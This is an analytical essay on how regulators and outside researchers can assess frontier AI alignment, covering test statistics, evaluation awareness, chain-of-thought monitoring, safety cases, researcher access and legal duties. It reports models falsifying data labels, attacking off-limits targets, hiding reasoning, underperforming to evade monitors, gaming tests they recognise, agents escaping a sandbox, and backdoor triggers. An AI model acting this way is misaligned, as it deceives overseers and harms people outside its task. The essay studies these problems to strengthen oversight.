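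A model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its alignment. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators need only be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities, which is hard but gives them a standard to meet. To judge alignment, they need to know what the model is disposed to do when it acts on its own, and Barnett and Thiergart say that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring this. Evaluators can set a honeypot, a situation in which a model could do harm apparently without being caught. A model that does the harm is misaligned, but one that declines may be aligned, may have recognized the test, or may be misaligned but not drawn to that particular opportunity.

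Tests of today's model also provide little evidence about the next one. Developers look for precursor abilities, milder skills that should appear before dangerous ones, but nobody can guarantee that order. A badly misaligned model might also do damage during training or internal use, before developers test it for release.

### What a clean record shows

Some arithmetic shows how little even a perfect test record establishes. Suppose that evaluators run 3,000 independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

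(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The record is therefore compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure. People use popular models many millions of times. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that failures too rare to worry about in a single use can add up to a substantial risk at that scale.

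Running more trials is possible, but making them resemble real use is harder, and a result from September 2026 shows why the resemblance matters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs the prompt explained how inaccurate data would do harm, and Astra falsified nothing. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.015% for those runs. In another 10,000 runs the prompt left out the explanation, and Astra falsified labels in 17, or 0.17%, which is more than eleven times the bound. A bound calculated from one kind of prompt can therefore be badly wrong for another, and real users will vary their prompts in far more ways than this test did.

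The trials must also be independent. Three thousand versions of one scenario that differ only in the names may provide little more information than a few dozen different scenarios.

### What a pass is worth if the model recognises the test

Statistical bounds assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Another calculation shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose that, before testing, a regulator puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 20%, and that aligned models pass the test 95% of the time. If misaligned models pass only 30% of the time, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

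(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07.

Passing the test lowers the estimated risk from 20% to about 7%. But if misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 90% of them pass, the same formula gives 19%, and the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

| | Misaligned models pass 30% of the time | Misaligned models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
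| Chance of misalignment before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a pass | 7% | 19% |
| After a fail | 78% | 33% |

All these inputs are invented, and in practice nobody knows which column applies. When models can recognise the test, a failure is also weaker evidence of misalignment, because a larger share of failures come from aligned models that slipped up. Repeating the test helps little unless it was good to begin with. A second, independent pass would lower the risk to about 2% in the middle column but only to 18% in the right-hand one. The actual improvement would be smaller still, because a model that recognised the first test would probably recognise the second.

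The right-hand column describes models that recognise a test and take advantage of it. Researchers have much better evidence that models recognise tests than that they exploit that knowledge.

### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers usually call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, measured it in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored highest in its family. Some of the measured difference came from the style of whichever model had written the real-use transcripts, a bias they could only partly correct. Their method also asks models directly,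 so it can't show how often a model would raise the question itself.

Models sometimes say that they may be being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting these remarks probably underestimates how often models recognize tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations using only the models' internal activations, with a score above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. The signal may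 partly reflect style, since honesty tests look different from ordinary chat, and the models are much smaller than frontier models. Still, the result suggests that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier work that includes some reassuring findings. Knecht and colleagues found that models which said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 25 models' compliance with requests when they thought they were observed and when they thought they were not, and found a gap above 1% in only 5. But Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which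 suggests that knowing about tests can inflate a safety score. Li and colleagues also cite several teams that changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested.

So most models in these studies do not seem to game tests much, but some can, and models are getting better at recognising tests. In the calculation above, the true pass rate of misaligned models therefore probably lies between 30% and 90%, and may be rising. A more precise estimate is hard because the models that matter most are those that hide their misalignment well, and researchers can't assemble a sample of them.

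### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce the next turn. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might.

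Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment at all for the same reason.

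Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges that seemed to give it internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for good reasons. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. But the institute notes that models from other developers have called an environment fake shortly before taking out-of-scope actions in real incidents.

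### What monitoring can add

OpenAI's results for Astra weaken the case that regulators could make up for unreliable tests by monitoring models at work, above all by reading their chains of thought. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. Monitors that read only the reasoning, and those that saw everything, did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline arose because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing, before it acts. When it reasoned at length, most of the gap closed. A monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of that gain came from a task in which Astra tried to conceal a violation and did so more clumsily than Sol.

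Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to get past a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect this, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. In a few cases, merely knowing about a monitor led Astra to try to evade it.

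This ability has limits. In one set of sabotage tasks, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that require long reasoning should remain easier to monitor. Most of the evasion happened because testers had asked for it, so it demonstrates Astra's ability but gives little evidence of whether Astra would do the same unprompted.

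The fall in monitorability also makes Astra's apparent improvement in alignment harder to interpret. OpenAI identified misaligned actions in the coding simulation by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's are less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to misaligned actions that went undetected. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better where OpenAI measured outcomes. In simulated office work without special instructions about asking permission, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in a misaligned outcome, compared with 18.8% of Sol's.

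Nobody has explained why Astra has greater control over its reasoning, and OpenAI, which trained it, is still looking for the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward Astra for how its reasoning looked, and quite confident that the model's architecture is not responsible. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the new architecture alarmed them less for its effect on Astra than for the precedent it set for designs whose reasoning nobody could read. Even if a disclosure law had compelled OpenAI to share everything it knew, the regulator would still have had no explanation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

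### What safety cases can now show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It improves on a list of test scores because the developer has to explain how the scores support the conclusion. Some of the arguments now available are much stronger than others.

The most familiar argument is that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. This works best for misuse, where evaluators have better access to the model than attackers do and the weights are secure. The argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, since no test can rule out an ability that the evaluators failed to draw out. A developer of a very capable model may instead argue that its safeguards would contain the model even if it were misaligned. Researchers have sketched how to structure such an argument, but according to Bodkin and colleagues nobody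 has yet demonstrated one in full. The near-perfect record of OpenAI's specialised monitor would be useful evidence for this argument, but only for the kinds of sabotage it covered.

Arguments that a model is itself aligned are the weakest, and at present they are mostly comparative. OpenAI said it released Astra partly because Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. This seems to be true, but Sol sets a low standard. In one honeypot test of extremely hard hacking problems, Sol mounted a substantial attack on infrastructure outside its task in 55.4% of runs. Astra made no such attack, but OpenAI warned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Evidence that a model is safer than its predecessor does not show that it is safe enough, which is what a safety case has to show.

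Better methods would make the same legal duty provide more assurance. Suppose researchers learned to suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested without otherwise changing how it behaves. An evaluator could then run an existing test with that signal suppressed. If this cut the pass rate of misaligned models from 90% to 30%, the chance that a model that passed was misaligned would fall from 19% to 7%, with no change to the law. Experiments that strengthen or suppress the signal are a start, but they require access to a model's internals, and strong interventions can degrade the model. In some of Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the model stopped producing answers.

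### Whether weak assurance still does some good

Oversight can catch gross failures even when it can't certify success. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack out-of-scope targets in 12% of runs. At that rate, 25 runs would have about a 96% chance of showing at least one attack, whereas a one-in-a-million failure would almost certainly not appear. A second tester with different ideas can also find what the developer's own tests missed. OpenAI's honeypot and the institute's test both gave Astra very hard hacking problems and a chance to attack something off limits, but OpenAI recorded no attacks while the institute recorded 60.

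The institute's result was also useful for alignment research. In a subset of runs likely to produce the behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning, yet still often crossed them. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, attacks fell to 2 in 500. Researchers can infer that the problem lies largely in how Astra treats limits that nobody has spelled out, which is a more precise target than "misalignment". This reply to the sceptics is convincing, but only for failures that are common and that the model doesn't conceal. Many people most fear a model that conceals its failures.

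Oversight can also expose missing evidence. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. A developer would have to argue, for example, that its evaluators had thought of every serious route to harm, that a model which failed the practice tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the evaluators had drawn out the model's full abilities. Many of these assumptions can't currently be justified for a model acting on its own, and it would be useful for developers to admit this publicly. Apollo did something similar when it said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence, which gave readers a better picture than the rates alone.

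However, officials, journalists and customers may remember that a model passed and forget the caveats. Weak tests could then leave them more confident than no tests would. Requiring the assumptions to appear next to the results would reduce that danger but probably not remove it.

The strongest reply is that a regulator can withhold approval when the evidence is inadequate. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the regulator doesn't need a test that proves alignment. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. But this approach could be very demanding. Suppose a regulator accepted no more than a 1% chance that a model that passed its test was misaligned. If the chance before testing were 20%, as assumed above, the test would have to catch about 96% of misaligned models. No available test is likely to be that good if models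 recognise tests even moderately often.

A regulator that applied this standard strictly would therefore approve very little. People who think frontier development is too dangerous to continue would consider this the right result, but everyone else would have reason to want weaker evidence accepted, and approval would then mean what a pass means now. The power to refuse approval protects the public when alignment methods are poor, but it doesn't help a regulator tell an aligned model from a misaligned one.

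### If alignment has no general solution

Großmann thinks governments should not wait for better alignment methods, because a general solution may never come and waiting would delay measures that people already need. People disagree about what a model should be aligned with, and their values change, partly under the influence of AI. Even with a fixed target, he argues, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He cites proofs that checking non-trivial alignment properties over all possible inputs is computationally intractable for simple neural networks and impossible in general for more powerful designs. He also cites proof that no finite set of observations can certify such a property for open-ended use. Models that are aligned individually can still do harm when they interact. In one experiment he describes, groups of AI agents met business goals better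 than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

The mathematical results are less damaging to alignment research than they may sound, because they concern the worst case. Großmann accepts that people can verify restricted systems and achieve narrow, well-specified objectives. Engineers successfully check many particular programs for errors, even though they can't write a program that checks every possible one. Großmann also considers Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to derive quantitative safety guarantees from a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. He objects that the guarantees would be only as good as the model of the world, which would have to stay accurate as the environment changes.

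If Großmann is right, there is still a case for oversight, but its purpose would need to change. The limits that prevent a developer from certifying its model's alignment also apply to a regulator, so a one-off certificate would make little sense. He recommends measures that don't require knowing a model's true goals: continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, repeated decisions about which uses to restrict, clear responsibility for whoever deploys an AI agent, and institutions that can recover from failures.

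Limiting exposure is the simplest example. A record of 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out 1,000 failures in a million similar uses, but the same failure rate would produce only about one failure in a thousand uses. A regulator that restricted a new model to a thousand closely watched uses could therefore accept much weaker evidence of alignment than one that allowed a general release, provided that no single failure could be catastrophic.

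## Whether outside researchers gain access to the models

Casper and colleagues point out that the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available before 2020. Today anyone can pay to send questions to most frontier models, but with closed models only the developer's staff can routinely study the weights or the training. Disclosure laws do little to change this, because research consists largely of asking new questions and running experiments to answer them, and a report covers only the questions its writer thought of.

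The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. The report includes all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Alignment researchers would find this useful, but companies need to publish only a summary, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Even the full report would not let a reader change a prompt and run the test again. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra occasionally falsified data labels in a test, but researchers need to experiment on the model to find out why.

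### What access different kinds of research need

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a level called grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives an evaluator some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. They classify fine-tuning (training a model further) as white-box access. They treat information about the model and time to study it as separate from access to the model itself, because an evaluator can have a model's weights without knowing how the company trained it.

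| Research | Example question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Does the model break a limit more often when nobody has spelled it out? | Outputs, preferably with the chain of thought and a version that has few safeguards |
| Measuring rare answers | How likely is one particular harmful answer? | Log-probabilities, or a great many outputs |
| Interpretability | Do the model's activations differ between tests and real use? | Activations and weights |
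| Training studies | Which part of training taught the model to control its written reasoning? | Checkpoints, training data and records, and the ability to fine-tune or retrain |

Log-probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose that a model gives a certain one-word answer with probability *p* = 0.001. Someone who can only collect outputs will see it about once in 1,000 attempts. The relative standard error of an estimate from *n* attempts is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), so getting it down to 10% takes

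*n* = 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.1²) ≈ 100,000 attempts.

A single query may be enough with log-probabilities, but they help less with long tasks, where a model could do the same harm through many sequences of actions.

Studies of training need the most access, because a finished model's weights don't show the order in which it learned things. To investigate why Astra has so much control over its written reasoning, researchers could compare checkpoints from different stages, or repeat part of the training with one ingredient removed. Repeating that training would take far more computing power than most universities have. The cost of computing power also limits simpler studies, such as those that require 100,000 attempts. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can use only the commercial version of a model may also face limits on how often they can query it, and that its safeguards may hide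 what it can do.

### What the laws give evaluators and researchers

The Code provides for outside access both before and after a model's release. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have independent evaluators test it, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators should receive adequate access, including, "as appropriate", activations, log-probabilities or similar raw outputs, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, computing power, engineering support and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example that suits most tests. These provisions cover most of the access in the table but do not mention earlier checkpoints.

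Under the Code, access is appropriate if it meets "best practice", the "state of the art" or "more innovative" standards. Charnock and colleagues think these standards currently correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. On that reading, a company could sometimes comply without showing an evaluator any of a model's internals. Evaluators have also had much less time than the Code envisages. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra.

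After releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. A university group could use this access for behavioural tests but probably not for interpretability, because this part of the Code does not list activations. The stated purpose is to monitor systemic risks, which include loss of control through misalignment, so a lot of alignment research would qualify. A group testing a new training method would have a weaker claim.

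This part of the Code also contains a safe harbour, under which signatories promise not to retaliate against the evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. An evaluator loses this protection by deliberately disrupting the service, misusing confidential user data, endangering public safety, using findings as a threat or ignoring the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The terms for evaluators who test a model before release are vaguer. These evaluators keep control over publication, but any confidentiality agreement they have signed still applies, and a company could insist on a strict one.

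The safe harbour binds only the companies that sign the Code, so it does not protect an evaluator from prosecutors or from customers whose data the evaluator has seen. It also seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has accepted. Someone who tests a model uninvited, perhaps because the company turned them down, would probably have to rely on the general law.

American state laws do less for outside researchers. California and New York do not require developers to let independent evaluators test their models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends going further by having at least one qualified evaluator publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports. The Illinois auditor will see more than other outsiders, but only to judge compliance, and evidence of compliance may be of little use for research. California's whistleblower protection covers employees,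 and none of the main duties in the three laws comes with a safe harbour for outside researchers.

### What companies have agreed to

Agreements with AI companies have given some evaluators deeper access than the Code promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Anthropic's first detailed arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

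Leaving out architecture matters for alignment because changing a model's architecture can make its reasoning harder to read. METR might notice that a new model had become harder to monitor, but it would struggle to confirm that the architecture was the cause or to warn about the next such model.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. They will examine whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether strong tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide selected checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and conversations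 with its researchers. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will study the models' internals.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only what each assessment needs. That may be enough for a planned experiment, and access to checkpoints is what training studies have lacked. But people who must say in advance what they need are less likely to find a problem nobody expected.

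The agreements also determine how much the rest of the field can learn. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly criticise these redactions but not reveal the redacted text. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need approval to publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. These terms are better than they might have been, since Reuters had earlier reported that both companies wanted significant control over publication. Other researchers may still read a conclusion without the evidence they would need to build on it.

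The companies choose their evaluators, which makes independence harder to guarantee. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties. University researchers have industry ties too. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

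Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, were among the researchers who had warned that readable reasoning was fragile. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), both believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

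### Small models as substitutes

Researchers could do white-box work without entering a company if developers released small models that resembled their large ones. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a legal requirement. Within one to three months of deploying a frontier model, a developer would publish the weights of an "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would give the analog a similar architecture, train it on the same data, and then train it to imitate the larger model, a process called distillation. Anyone could inspect the analog or train it further.

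The proposal depends on discoveries in small models carrying over to large ones. The main evidence for this concerns steering vectors, which are directions along which researchers can shift a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues worked with a model of 0.5 billion parameters that misbehaved whenever its input contained a hidden trigger. They found a vector that suppressed the misbehaviour and used a small neural network to translate it for models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Lee and colleagues moved vectors from models of 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

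These results are encouraging, but they involve much smaller differences in model size than the proposal does. The target model was at most eight times the size of the source, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Somebody would also have to translate each vector and test it on the frontier model. This requires access to that model's internals, so only the developer or an embedded evaluator could find out whether an outsider's discovery transferred.

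Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that certain behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Even full-size models from the same company can differ greatly. Astra, for example, has far more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor. Distillation might copy such an ability into a small analog, but the analog would have learned it by imitation, so studying the analog would reveal little about how Astra acquired it. Finding a problem in an analog is therefore a good reason to check the frontier model, but finding none is weak evidence that the frontier model is safe.

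Successful transfer would also create a risk, because if a vector that suppresses bad behaviour works on both models, one that suppresses refusals may too. Attackers can't easily apply vectors to a closed model, but they could use the analog to develop prompts that get past its safeguards, then try those prompts on the original. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that developers check for this risk before releasing an analog. The check would be hardest to pass for close copies, which would also be the most useful to researchers.

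The proposal probably also underestimates the cost. It puts an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Of this, $70,053 pays for 5,700 hours of processor time to train the model from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second could get through about 170 billion tokens in that time. But the proposal calls for training the analog on the same data as the frontier model. If that were 10 trillion tokens, the analog would need almost 60 times as many. Training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on all of them would cost about $4 million, or some 4% of the frontier budget that the proposal assumes, which a large developer could still afford.

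Upadhyay and colleagues also point to more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's openly released Llama models. This is good evidence that researchers will use open weights when they are available. But researchers already have many open models, so the benefit of a mandate would come from each analog's resemblance to a particular closed model. An analog could help researchers decide which experiments are worth running on the closed model, but they would still need access to that model to run them.

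### Security and access in 2026

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to carry out a cyberattack, and that one who has studied a company's safety filters knows how to get around them. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. If the weights leaked, nobody could recall them. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards can probably manage the risks, but the potential harm from a leak grows as models become more capable.

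Governments may also restrict access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing safeguards. Hoefer notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the order was not public and that people disputed how serious the problem was.

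The controls did not last long. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

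Researchers lost access to both models. For two weeks no customer could use either one, and the order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have been working on them. The exemption then allowed those employees and the trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed under the controls until June 30. It is unknown how much alignment research this delayed. The order may do more damage as a precedent, because Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) warns that the government could restrict any developer's next model in the same way. It also reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American developers from frontier models altogether.

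Restricted release has had a clearer effect on outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners only, without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director later wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model at release. The June controls had ended two months earlier and Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision, so it would be wrong to attribute the exclusion to export law.

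Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to Politico. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites newspaper reports that the White House reversed the decision in October. The institute had caught Astra attacking off-limits targets when OpenAI's own honeypot test had not, so denying the institute access could leave serious failures undiscovered.

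Export law can also affect researchers when the model is not export-controlled. Homeland Security News Wire notes that testing a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. American export rules exempt fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. But as Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains, the exemption generally applies only if they accept no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. An academic who agrees to let a company redact a paper in exchange for access might therefore lose the exemption.

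### Possible compromises

Companies can allow much white-box research without handing over weights. A researcher could send experiments through an interface that returns activations and permits fine-tuning while the weights stay on the company's machines. Other industries routinely use on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, personnel screening and logs of everything a visitor does. The Code already allows signatories to provide post-release access on their premises or on hardware they supply. For foreign researchers, Homeland Security News Wire proposes a published, risk-based vetting framework, which would be more predictable than orders sent to individual companies.

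A secure enclave goes further by letting a researcher's code run on a company's model or data in a protected computing environment, without exposing either party's secrets. This could give researchers access to training data that a company would never release. However, according to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves probably need to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them widely, and current ones require all parties to be online at once. Any of these arrangements would also take up the time of security staff, who may have little experience running them.

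The best compromise depends on the research. Most interpretability studies could probably work through a well-designed interface. Training studies are better done on a company's premises, where researchers can use checkpoints, records and a lot of computing power, as Apollo is to do at OpenAI. Places for on-site researchers will be scarce, and a developer that allocates its own can favour those whose questions are convenient. A public body could instead award places on the merits of written proposals, as observatories do with telescope time, and let the developer object only on security grounds.

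## How legal duties change what developers study

Outsiders get little access to closed models, so developers' own staff do much of the alignment research that depends on weights or training records. Their research topics depend partly on what their employer has to prove. If a company can't legally sell a model until it has shown that the model has some property, and no good method for showing this exists, the company has a commercial reason to pay for one.

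OpenAI imposed a requirement of this kind on itself in 2026. In July some of its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, while staff studied how models behaved in smaller runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The large run therefore depended on researchers who could supply that evidence. OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, so the episode illustrates how a legal requirement could create demand for alignment research but doesn't show that an existing law has done so.

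Much of the effort went into containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. A developer can meet a duty to train safely by containing the model, but may learn nothing about the model's goals by doing so. A duty that applies at release should do more for alignment research, because customers want models that can use the internet and act on their computers, and a developer can't sell that while keeping the model sealed off.

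### Duties to use the best methods and duties to do research

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models with state-of-the-art methods, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without new legislation. Once researchers publish a clearly better test, an older one may no longer satisfy the law. This helps good methods spread and gives a university group that invents one a ready set of users.

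The duty does less to make developers invent methods themselves. A company that publishes a better test raises its own legal burden and gives rivals the test for free, so it may prefer not to publish. But a company that already runs an expensive test has a reason to publish it, since doing so could force rivals to pay for the same test.

"State of the art" also leaves a lot to interpretation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes a spectrum from broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, to specific rules that name the evaluation protocol. Principles adapt better, while rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, because developers are better placed than regulators to invent safety practices, and making requirements more specific over time. But they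 also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise. Under those conditions, a developer can choose the least demanding interpretation of a principle. They therefore want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely. Without that supervision, a principle probably creates little demand for new methods.

A legislature could instead order developers to do safety research. Schuett and colleagues include research on AI risks among the nine safety practices to which they apply their framework, but none of the main duties in the European and American laws requires alignment research as such. An obvious rule would be a quota, say 10% of a company's computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team. It dissolved the team less than a year later,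 amid reports that the team had never received its share. Outsiders would have found it hard to check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge.

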